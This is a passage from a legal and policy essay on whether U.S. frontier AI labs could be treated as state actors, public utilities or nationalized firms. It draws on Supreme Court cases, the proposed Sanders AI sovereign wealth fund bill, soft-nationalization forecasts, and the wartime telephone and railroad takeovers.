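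In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York was not responsible for nursing homes' decisions to move patients, even though the state licensed and subsidized the homes and paid most patients' bills. Those decisions rested on doctors' medical judgment, under standards the state had not written. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only when it has used "coercive power" or has encouraged the decision so strongly that the law must treat it as the state's own.

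The Court has never said exactly how much encouragement is enough. It found enough in 1989, in a case about federal rules that allowed railroads to test workers for alcohol and drugs after certain accidents and safety violations. The rules didn't require those tests, but they overrode union contracts that prohibited testing, stopped railroads from bargaining away their right to test, and gave the government access to results. The Court treated the tests as government searches, though it upheld them as reasonable. If Congress allowed labs to scan private conversations for signs of a planned attack, on similar terms, the scans could be government searches even though no lab had to run them.

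A lab may also do part of the government's work. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argue that companies selling AI for government decisions should sometimes be liable for constitutional violations themselves, because their software supplies the reasoning behind those decisions. In one of their examples, an algorithm cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32 in 2016, and nobody could explain why. Patients in Arkansas and Idaho won lawsuits over cuts like this, but they sued the state agencies, not the software companies. If courts accepted this argument for company liability, a lab whose model decided who got benefits would have constitutional duties in that work but not in the rest of its business.

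### When a company is itself the government

In 1992, Michael Lebron agreed to rent a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. His advertisement attacked the Coors brewing family for supporting conservative causes, and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, rejected it as political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment. Amtrak seemed to have a simple defense, because Congress had stated in the law creating the railroad that it was not a government agency.

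The Supreme Court ruled for Lebron 8–1. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes when the government:

- creates it by a special law;
- does so to pursue governmental objectives;
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions. Congress had created it to save passenger trains, and the president appointed six of its nine directors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress could exempt Amtrak from statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act by declaring that it was not a government agency, but could not free it from respecting constitutional rights that way. Otherwise, he argued, a state could bring back segregated trains by running them through a state-owned corporation. A lab that met the same conditions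 might therefore have to respect free speech without having to answer public records requests.

Scalia contrasted Amtrak with companies in which the government had a smaller role. The president appointed only three of the 15 directors of Comsat, a satellite company that Congress set up in the 1960s. The government owned 20% of the Second Bank of the United States in the early nineteenth century and appointed five of its 25 directors. Scalia also distinguished Amtrak from a private company whose stock comes into federal hands, which might be "merely in the temporary control of the Government".

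That last remark matters for AI because most ownership proposals would give the government shares in a company that already exists. Lower courts have taken it seriously. In 2008 a federal agency took over the failing mortgage company Fannie Mae and assumed the powers of its directors and shareholders. In 2017, almost nine years into the takeover, a federal appeals court still held that Fannie Mae was not part of the government, because the takeover was temporary in principle.

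The Supreme Court returned to Amtrak in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Congress had let Amtrak help write punctuality standards that could lead to penalties for freight railroads, which objected that a private company cannot have the power to regulate others. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too, based on how it worked in practice, including federal supervision of its priorities and its dependence on federal money. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Dept. of Transportation v. Assn. of Am. Railroads* explains that actual federal control outweighed Congress's statement that Amtrak was not part of the government. But the president still appointed most of Amtrak's board in 2015, so the decision doesn't establish that practical control is enough when the government doesn't control a majority of the board.

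A government body doesn't have to be a utility. The president appoints the entire board of the Legal Services Corporation, which pays for legal help for poor people, but the corporation doesn't have to fund every group that applies. A nationalized lab could likewise serve only the military and have no duty to sell to the public.

### Pressure applied through other companies

Officials can also pressure a company's suppliers or customers. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida high school in 2018. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, she privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the NRA.

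The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten those companies in order to punish the group for its views. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

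In *Vullo*, the NRA sued the official who had allegedly threatened Lloyd's, so it did not have to prove that Lloyd's had become part of the state. That makes the case more useful to an AI lab than *Blum* or *Lebron*. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth put the same kind of indirect pressure on Anthropic by trying to stop defense contractors, including companies it needed, from doing any business with it.

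### Proposals for public ownership

In February 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to plan a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The order didn't mention AI. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

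On June 5, 2026, Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would have donated shares to a public wealth fund. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out". In July, Moon reported that Sam Altman had proposed that each leading AI company contribute a 5% stake. By December, neither plan had given the government a stake in a frontier lab.

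#### The Intel precedent

The administration had already bought shares in other companies. In August 2025 it turned $8.9 billion of promised federal funding for the chipmaker Intel into 9.9% of the company's shares. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories.

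Intel is plainly private under *Lebron*. But Trump publicly demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, 15 days before the deal, so the government's small stake is a poor measure of the influence it had. The government has even more formal power over U.S. Steel, though it owns almost none of the company. A single "golden share" lets the president veto some plant closures and a move of the headquarters. A golden share in an AI lab could let the president veto new models without giving the government anywhere near a majority of the board.

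#### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Sanders released a much larger proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. They would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of every class of stock. A company with 100 shares, for example, would have to issue another 100 to the government. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead, giving the government a majority.

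A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and appoint "the largest number" of representatives to each board that the shares allowed. The bill doesn't fix the government's share of the seats, although The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*, written before the bill came out, had predicted "equal board representation".

In practice, the government could get more than half of the board seats. Under the usual rule in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the candidates with the most votes win. If the government cast all of its 100 votes for its own candidates and the other shareholders cast only 80 of theirs, the government could fill every seat up for election. The labs' special arrangements would complicate this. At Anthropic, for example, the government would get half of the special class of shares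 that lets the independent trust elect most directors, so the government and the trust could deadlock.

The government's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from shareholder lawsuits even when those goals conflicted with the company's financial interests.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay each American more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would take about $350 billion a year in cash, and Anthropic, for one, was still reporting an operating loss in the fall. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, the fund couldn't sell its shares, and the bill doesn't explain where else the money would come from.

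In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it passed, shareholders would probably argue that the "tax" was really a taking of property. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year. The government would reply that Congress has broad power to tax, and that the growers' case did not involve a tax.

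#### The case against public stakes, and the reply

Many critics object that the government would be both an owner and a regulator of AI companies. DeHaven points out that it also buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them, so he doubts that it could treat them neutrally. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* predicts that a share of the profits would lead to the government having a say in how whole industries develop. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may welcome such an arrangement as protection against regulation and Chinese competition.

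The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that suppliers would care more about connections in the White House than about better products. It also argues that directors with the same official goals would make competing labs behave alike. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but this ban would be hard to enforce because the directors could vote the same way at every company without discussing it.

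Supporters answer that the current owners are not neutral either. Senator Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on the work of millions of people, who should share the profits and be able to slow the technology down. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) say in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". To address some of the objections, the bill would bar commissioners from owning AI stocks, prohibit the fund from bailing out a failing company, and require the commission to publish its votes every quarter.

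The bill's weakest safeguard is the commission's independence, which relies on the same limit on firing commissioners that the Supreme Court struck down in *Trump v. Slaughter*. If the courts struck it down here too, the president could fire commissioners for how they voted, and so gain great influence over half the votes at every large AI company.

### Four arrangements, from a small stake to a threat

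#### A 5% stake without votes

If OpenAI gave the government 5% of its stock without voting rights, it would remain private. The government did not create the company and would appoint none of its directors, whereas it appointed five directors of the Second Bank of the United States. A user who lost an account over political views would therefore have no constitutional claim against OpenAI. A competitor that lost a federal contract to OpenAI could cite the stake as a sign of bias, but would have to complain to the agency that awarded the contract.

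#### Half the shares and half the board

A strict reading of *Lebron* would leave a half-owned lab private, because its founders created it under ordinary corporate law and the government would appoint only half of its board, not a majority. At least one court has been less strict. In 2004 a federal appeals court in New York held that the library in Westport, Connecticut, was part of the state for constitutional purposes, although the town appointed only half of its trustees. But the town also provided most of the library's money, which the government would not do for a lab.

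The Sanders bill would give a user a stronger argument that a lab is part of the state than the Fannie Mae takeover did, because the government's half-ownership would have no end date and its directors would have a legal duty to pursue public goals. A court's decision would probably depend on who won votes in practice. The court would have good reason to call the lab private if private directors could still block the government's directors. If the government kept electing most of the board because other shareholders didn't vote, that conclusion would be hard to defend after the 2015 Amtrak decision.

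The commission would be a government body in either case. If it used its votes to stop a model from criticizing the president, the lab's other shareholders could challenge those votes as government censorship without having to prove that the whole company was part of the state.

#### Government approval of each customer

*Jackson* distinguishes approving a company's choice from making the choice for it. Suppose a lab submits the names of 30 customers and officials reject ten. The government has decided to exclude those ten, so they could sue it if, for example, it rejected them for their political views. A customer the lab never proposed could hold only the lab responsible.

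The rejected customers would still have to show that the government had violated one of their rights. If Congress had made the lab a utility, they would be entitled to service and could complain that they were denied a hearing. Otherwise, they probably could not.

Responsibility is harder to assign when approval is officially voluntary, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Under *Blum*, a court would ask whether OpenAI had a real choice. The export order that forced Anthropic's newest models offline earlier that month would be strong evidence that it did not. But a company missing from the list might never learn whether OpenAI or the government had left it off.

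#### A policy change under threat

Suppose an official threatens to block a lab's exports unless its model stops discussing a war. The lab would have the best claim, and it could sue the official under the principle in *Vullo* without giving in first. But it might choose not to, because it would still need the government's permission and business.

If the lab complied, its users could try to sue the official, but they would first have to show that the threat had caused the lab to change its policy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a suit by social media users who said that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the pressure started, so the users couldn't show that officials had caused their particular losses. A lab's users would have a much stronger case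 if they had an email tying the new policy to a specific threat.

Suing the lab would be even harder. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the West Coast rejected an antivaccine group's suit against Meta because the group hadn't shown that the government was responsible for Meta's rules on vaccine posts. In 1999 the same court said that a private employer should not normally be liable as a government actor just for obeying a federal requirement. On that view, an official who threatened a lab could be liable, while the lab, as another victim, would not be. Other courts have put more weight on the statement in *Blum* that a coerced choice counts as the state's own, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

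An official might also threaten a lab to make it loosen a restriction, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Such a threat may be unconstitutional if it punishes the lab for speaking out or goes beyond the contract.

### What a successful plaintiff could get

A plaintiff who won against federal officials could usually get an order stopping the violation, but probably no money. Catherine Jackson sued under an 1871 civil rights law that allows damages only for violations committed under state or local authority. The Supreme Court has let people seek damages from individual federal officials in a few other situations, but in 2022 it refused to allow them for retaliation against speech. In 2001 it refused to allow such suits against a private company that ran a halfway house for federal prisoners. If federal control made a lab part of the government, a user it had banned over political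 views might therefore get the account back but no compensation.

State officials are only slightly easier to sue for damages than federal officials. Even after the NRA won unanimously in the Supreme Court, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune because the law had not clearly forbidden what she was accused of doing in 2018.

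## Could present trends lead to utility or agency status?

Since 2025, federal officials have taken more control over frontier labs while leaving them in private hands, and they will probably continue to do so. But they have relied mainly on powers over exports and contracts, which can't give the public a right to service or make a lab part of the government. Congress would almost certainly have to authorize either change. President Wilson took over the railroads and telephones during the First World War, but under statutes that limited how long the government could keep them.

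### The forecast of soft nationalization

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers predicted that the government would take control of frontier labs piece by piece, a process they called "soft nationalization". As officials grew more worried about national security, they would choose from many measures, ranging from reporting rules and limits on who could be a customer to government board seats and buying the company outright. The researchers expected officials to treat a full takeover as a last resort, because it would be legally difficult and might cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

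The researchers were largely right about the methods officials would use. In 2026 officials tested models before release, approved OpenAI's first partners for GPT-5.6 and issued an export order requiring Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, but they did not take over a lab. Events also moved faster than the researchers had imagined. In their mildest scenario, set in early 2027, officials posted liaisons at labs and limited where leading AI scientists could travel. By then the export order had forced two models off the market.

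The researchers' prediction of steady escalation was less accurate. President Trump began his term by revoking President Biden's reporting rules, and federal judge Rita Lin later blocked some of the Trump administration's measures against Anthropic. The researchers also assumed that officials would use these powers to protect national security, but Lin found that officials had used some of them to punish Anthropic for its criticism.

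The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the process into three stages. The table compares each stage with events up to December 2026.

| Stage | What the government gains | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports and information about large computing clusters | Labs let the government test models voluntarily; no general federal law required them to report |
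| Conditional permission | A say in when a risky model comes out and who may use it | The June export order and the staged release of GPT-5.6, both temporary |
| Operational integration | Classified development, secure facilities and first claim on computing capacity | Defense and intelligence agencies used the labs' models; the government had no known general claim on their computers |

The export order ended in a way that fits the stage of conditional permission. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the outage at 18 days. According to an article posted by the Economic Security Project, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to report any malicious use it found and to develop safety protocols with officials for both existing and later models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose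 the restrictions "should circumstances change". The government therefore had a lasting arrangement with Anthropic after the short emergency, without a new statute.

The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington further:

- a model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, strategic planning or automated research;
- officials learn too late about a major training run or release;
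- the military comes to depend on frontier models;
- China makes a breakthrough, or the United States suffers a similar shock from abroad.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, was an early case of a model crossing a threshold. Military dependence is harder to judge. The Department of War could blacklist Anthropic because other labs were willing to supply the military, which therefore depended more on the industry than on any one company. A president has less reason to take over a supplier that the military can replace.

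The Cairo Review argues that an extreme shock, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a sudden leap in AI's abilities, could lead to outright nationalization. Otherwise, it predicts that the labs will end up like defense contractors, with security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. They would not be agencies, because they would stay private. Nor would they be utilities, because they would answer to one powerful customer instead of having duties to all their customers.

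Wong and Shroff discuss utility regulation in *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, a broader survey published in The Atlantic in spring 2026. According to a Claw Times summary, they considered price caps tied to costs, reliability standards and a minimum level of access for all customers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who has since joined OpenAI, told them that AI could be regulated like internet, cable and telephone service, where "the government basically says how the providers can do business".

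The summary lists this possibility beside soft nationalization, but that doesn't show that one leads to the other. It also defines soft nationalization too broadly by including OpenAI's appointment of a retired director of the National Security Agency to its board, since OpenAI chose him and he no longer worked for the government.

### What happened to telephones and railroads

By 1913 AT&T had spent years buying competing phone companies and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. It had also gained control of Western Union, the leading telegraph company. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit that July, and the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, wanted the Post Office to own the telephone and telegraph lines. AT&T settled the dispute in December, when Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president, wrote to the attorney general promising that the company would sell its Western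 Union shares, stop buying competitors and connect independent phone companies to its long-distance network.

The settlement needed no new law because it consisted of promises by AT&T, which already had some legal duties. Congress had put interstate phone service under federal regulation in 1910, and states were setting up commissions to regulate local service. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, had accepted regulation in principle years earlier. He wanted a single national system, and regulation threatened that plan less than antitrust prosecution or government ownership did. In 1921 Congress let phone companies merge with federal approval, which freed AT&T to buy competitors again, and its regulated monopoly lasted until 1984.

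An AI lab might make a similar trade, accepting duties to customers in return for protection from state laws or lawsuits. But AT&T was offering regulators one system for the whole country. No lab could offer that while competing with two others for the same customers, and the three would want different terms.

#### The wartime takeovers

The government took over the telephone system while AT&T's bargain was in effect. In the summer of 1918, telegraph workers threatened to strike because Western Union was firing union members. In July, Congress passed a resolution that let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems during the war, as long as the government paid just compensation. Postmaster General Albert Burleson took charge, but AT&T's managers kept running the phone lines under a contract that protected the company's income.

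Burleson raised long-distance prices and added charges for new connections. Several states objected, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1919 that they couldn't block the federal rates. By then the war was over, customers were angry about prices, and telephone operators in New England had gone on strike. Congress ended federal control on July 31, 1919, and AT&T got its lines back with higher prices than before.

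The railroads followed a similar course. In late 1917, loaded freight cars were stuck outside eastern ports because nobody could unload them fast enough. Wilson took over the lines on December 28 under a 1916 army spending law that let a president seize transportation systems in wartime. In March 1918 Congress promised each railroad a yearly payment based on its average operating income over three prewar and early wartime years. It also required the government to return the lines within 21 months after peace.

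The government ran the railroads as one system and lost more than $1 billion. Rail unions wanted the government to buy the railroads, but Congress refused and returned them to their owners on March 1, 1920. The law that returned them also tightened utility regulation. It required railroads to get federal permission to build or abandon lines and to issue shares, and it let the regulator set minimum as well as maximum rates.

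A seizure can therefore lead to utility status without permanent government ownership. Legislators saw during federal operation that coordinating the lines had advantages, and they gave a regulator some of the power to do it. If the government ran an AI lab during a crisis, Congress might likewise return it to its owners with new duties. But the railroads were already common carriers in 1917, so Congress only had to strengthen an existing system.

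Crises can also create permanent agencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress replaced the private guards who screened airline passengers with federal employees at nearly every airport, and that arrangement remains in place. Screening was a service that airlines paid for, not a valuable business with shareholders to compensate. This suggests that a crisis could more easily make testing AI models a permanent government job than make ChatGPT a government product.

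### Four routes to a new legal status

A lab's status could change if Congress passed a utility statute, security controls kept growing, the government rescued a failing lab, or a president seized one in a crisis. Each route is missing a legal step, and only a utility statute would directly give customers new rights.

#### A utility statute

Congress would have to pass a bill that defined the regulated service and listed the duties. The president would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override a veto. The proposals closest to such a bill are Ramzanali and Rajan's sample neutrality bill and Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for federal charters.

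Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. According to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026), they plan legislation on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm, and limiting the effect of data centers on electricity bills. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI developers. These plans could produce a regulator, but the Reuters report mentions no proposal to make labs serve every customer or submit their prices for approval.

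Democrats have not agreed on how far to go either. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping regulation. After the election, Schneier and Sanders complained in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026) that the party still had no compelling plan. They want it to add "fair and universal access" to its agenda, a goal close to a utility's duty to serve.

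Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Stricter AI regulation also has public support. Schneier and Sanders cite an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted it. But a voter who wants dangerous models tested may have no opinion about whether a lab should give startups equal prices, so the survey is weak evidence of support for utility duties.

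Trump is the main obstacle to either status until his term ends in January 2029. Bloomberg reported that on November 19, 2026, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Congress would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as a spending or defense bill. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could overcome the president's opposition. He was talking about AI regulation in general. A short rule against mistreating competitors might fit into an annual bill, but a system for approving prices would be much harder to include.

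In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. States would then be free to experiment with utility duties, though these would face the same constitutional problems as any state law.

A financial crash might do more for utility regulation than a security scare. By itself, though, a crash in AI shares would be a better argument for stricter investor protection than for a duty to serve. In the 1920s, electric holding companies used layers of subsidiaries to push risk onto small investors and escape state regulators (Phenomenal World, 2026). The biggest collapsed in the Depression, and in 1935 Congress broke up the holding companies and brought the industry under federal regulation. AI labs also have complicated finances, and small investors can now buy Anthropic's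 shares. But electricity was different because households depended on one company, and most states had been regulating the industry for years.

Supporters of a statute include Ganesh Sitaraman and his colleagues at Vanderbilt. Sitaraman argues that utility law doesn't have to hold an industry back, because legislators often used it to get networks built faster and to encourage investment in businesses that relied on them. Startups that buy from labs would gain from equal treatment.

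Adam Thierer and other free-market critics oppose central control of AI. Lockwood objects that utilities are tied to customers in one place, whereas the AI supply chain faces competition from around the world. Congress could answer part of this objection by applying the same duties to foreign companies that sell AI services in the United States, but it would find it harder to regulate a free model that a customer downloads.

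#### Security controls that keep growing

This route initially needs the least new law. Officials can keep asking for early access, writing contract terms and using export rules. But Trump's June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing, so they would need other authority to make labs get permission before every release. Congress would also have to act to turn security controls into a duty to serve or government ownership.

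Security officials have an interest in wider powers, and some people in the industry want those officials to do more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that humans could lose control of AI "if we do not act". Anthropic has asked for a fair statutory process for blocking unsafe models. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI. The Cairo Review treats that wording as contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

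Opponents worry that "voluntary" review will turn into government gatekeeping. Others in the administration don't want to slow the labs at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Rivalry with China can justify both more government control of a model and its faster release.

Coercion could also damage the lab the government wants to control. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the Department of War forcing a lab to remove a model's restrictions. In this scenario, the department gets a model that will be out of date within months. The lab then falls behind the frontier because staff work less hard, senior researchers leave, investors start to worry about political risk, and customers go elsewhere.

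So far, Anthropic's experience doesn't support this. After the blacklisting and the export order, it took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, and investors then bought its shares in a record offering. But the export order lasted only 18 days, courts limited the damage from the blacklisting, and Anthropic still controlled its research. A longer fight over how to train its models might have driven away more people.

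jhallard also expects researchers to lose some of their power to resist as labs automate their work. A lab that depends on 200 people who could quit is hard to coerce. If it needed only 15 executives overseeing automated research, officials could put pressure on them through board seats, regulation or threats of personal liability. Security control would then become easier, although the lab would still have no duties to ordinary customers.

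The security controls could lead toward utility rules in one way, by creating problems that such rules would address. According to the Cairo Review, public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the problem with Claude Fable 5 that led to the export order. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells competing models. If cloud companies became informal safety inspectors for labs they compete with, Congress would have a stronger reason to make them treat every lab alike. Customers left off government-approved lists could also press for published criteria that anyone could meet. Both reforms would need a statute.

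#### Rescue of a failing lab

A lab could run out of money by promising to pay for more computers than its customers need. jhallard describes a "bailout trap" in which the government guarantees the lab's debts to protect its suppliers and lenders, then asks for board seats and closer supervision in return. Anthropic's computing commitments illustrate the risk, although the company has plenty of cash for now.

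The main missing step is for Congress to provide money. The Treasury rescued General Motors in 2009 with funds from a $700 billion program that Congress had created the previous fall, but the Treasury's authority to make new commitments under that program ended in 2010. Congress has also barred the Federal Reserve from setting up emergency lending for a single failing company. The administration got its Intel shares by converting subsidies already promised to the company, but the labs have no comparable subsidies to convert.

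Rescues have usually led to temporary government ownership. The government received about 61% of General Motors and sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. It owned Conrail for longer. Congress created Conrail to take over the lines of several failing railroads after the Penn Central Railroad went bankrupt in 1970. Conrail began running trains in 1976, and the government sold it to the public in 1987.

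Many customers of a failed AI lab could move to another lab, whereas Conrail's customers needed those particular tracks. A bankruptcy court could also keep the service running while Google, Microsoft or a group of investors bid for the models and hired the staff. One reader of Schneier's blog objected to his and Sanders's takeover proposal on the grounds that somebody would buy the pieces without government help. The case for a rescue would be stronger if the lab's collapse threatened to bring down cloud companies and banks, but the government could help those businesses without buying the lab.

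A bailout would also face opposition from people who want the government to own the labs. Schneier and Sanders support public ownership after a collapse but would give executives and investors no golden parachute. After readers misunderstood his call to nationalize the companies, Ackerman (2026) wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he would never rescue their owners. Several of Schneier's readers distrusted the current administration too much to want it in charge of an AI lab. Schneier and Sanders's proposal would also need Congress to design the public institution as well as fund it, because buying shares alone would leave the lab an ordinary corporation.

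#### Seizure in a crisis

A president who seized a lab without authorization from Congress would probably lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no power to do so, because no statute allowed the seizure and Congress had earlier declined to authorize seizures as a way of settling labor disputes.

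Older emergency laws would give a president only a little help in taking over an AI lab. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but that part expired in 1953. A 1948 military draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods the armed forces need. A data center might count as a plant, but answering questions with a model is hard to describe as supplying goods. The Communications Act allows the government to control wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but a lab's model isn't a telephone network. A careful president would ask Congress for a new law, as Wilson did for the telephones.

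Ackerman wants expropriation, and in his subtitle he offers the owners "$20 and bus fare". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, told The Atlantic that "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative" if AI replaced so many workers that a few companies ran most of the economy. Thierer opposes government ownership. Shareholders would almost certainly sue. The Atlantic concluded, according to Claw Times, that a full seizure is "in all likelihood not going to happen", and the Cairo Review says the United States is not close to formal nationalization. Both are judgments by people who follow the subject, not numerical forecasts.

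##### What the government would have to pay

If the government took ownership of a lab, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation, which usually means the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying one of them for $1 trillion would cost about a seventh of annual federal spending, not counting the cost of any more computers for the lab.

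The government couldn't lower the price of a lab by announcing a takeover and waiting for the shares to fall, because courts generally disregard a loss of value caused by the taking itself. They do count losses from ordinary business failure, so a lab that had lost its customers would be much cheaper. Lawful regulation that reduced profits before anyone planned a takeover could also lower the price. Lawyers would argue about how much of the decline came from the market and how much from official threats.

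Temporarily taking over a lab during an emergency could also be expensive. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner might be owed payment for lost customers as well as rent for the building and machines. Two years later, the Court made the government pay for some of a coal mine's operating losses during a wartime seizure. An AI lab could lose most of its customers much faster than the laundry did, because they can switch to a competitor online.

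Officials might try to save money by taking only a copy of a model. The lab could still use its own copy, but a court might find that the government had taken a valuable secret. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's compensation requirement. The amount owed would depend on what the government did with the copy, because using it inside a secure military network would cost the lab much less than publishing the weights or giving them to a competitor.

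Having to compensate the owners makes a takeover expensive, but it doesn't always delay one. If Congress authorized a seizure, the government could usually take the lab first and leave the owners to sue for any compensation they were still owed. In an emergency serious enough to persuade Congress, the cost might matter less than finding people who could run the lab.

### Customers and researchers who can leave

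A business that dislikes a new rule for American AI labs can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. Households that disliked Burleson's telephone prices in 1918 couldn't switch to a Canadian service. The Cairo Review argues that sudden, unexplained restrictions make downloadable Chinese models more attractive, since nobody in Washington can switch off a copy that a customer already has. Claw Times advises businesses to test at least two providers and design their software so that they can change models.

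Open-weight models were gaining share on some marketplaces before the June export order, mostly because they were cheap, so political risk only partly explains their growth. Developers who need the best model may also accept a good deal of regulation to get it. But every lab can argue that new duties would drive customers away, especially duties that raise prices or delay releases. Equal-treatment rules might instead help labs keep customers, because a customer with a legal right to service has less reason to fear a sudden cutoff by the lab.

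Researchers can also leave, and jhallard imagines that if the government pushes too hard, some will move to open-source projects or foreign labs and take part of the American lead with them. The government could restrict researchers' travel or bar businesses from using Chinese models. Such a ban would keep more customers with American labs, but it would also weaken price competition, which would strengthen the case for regulating those labs as utilities.
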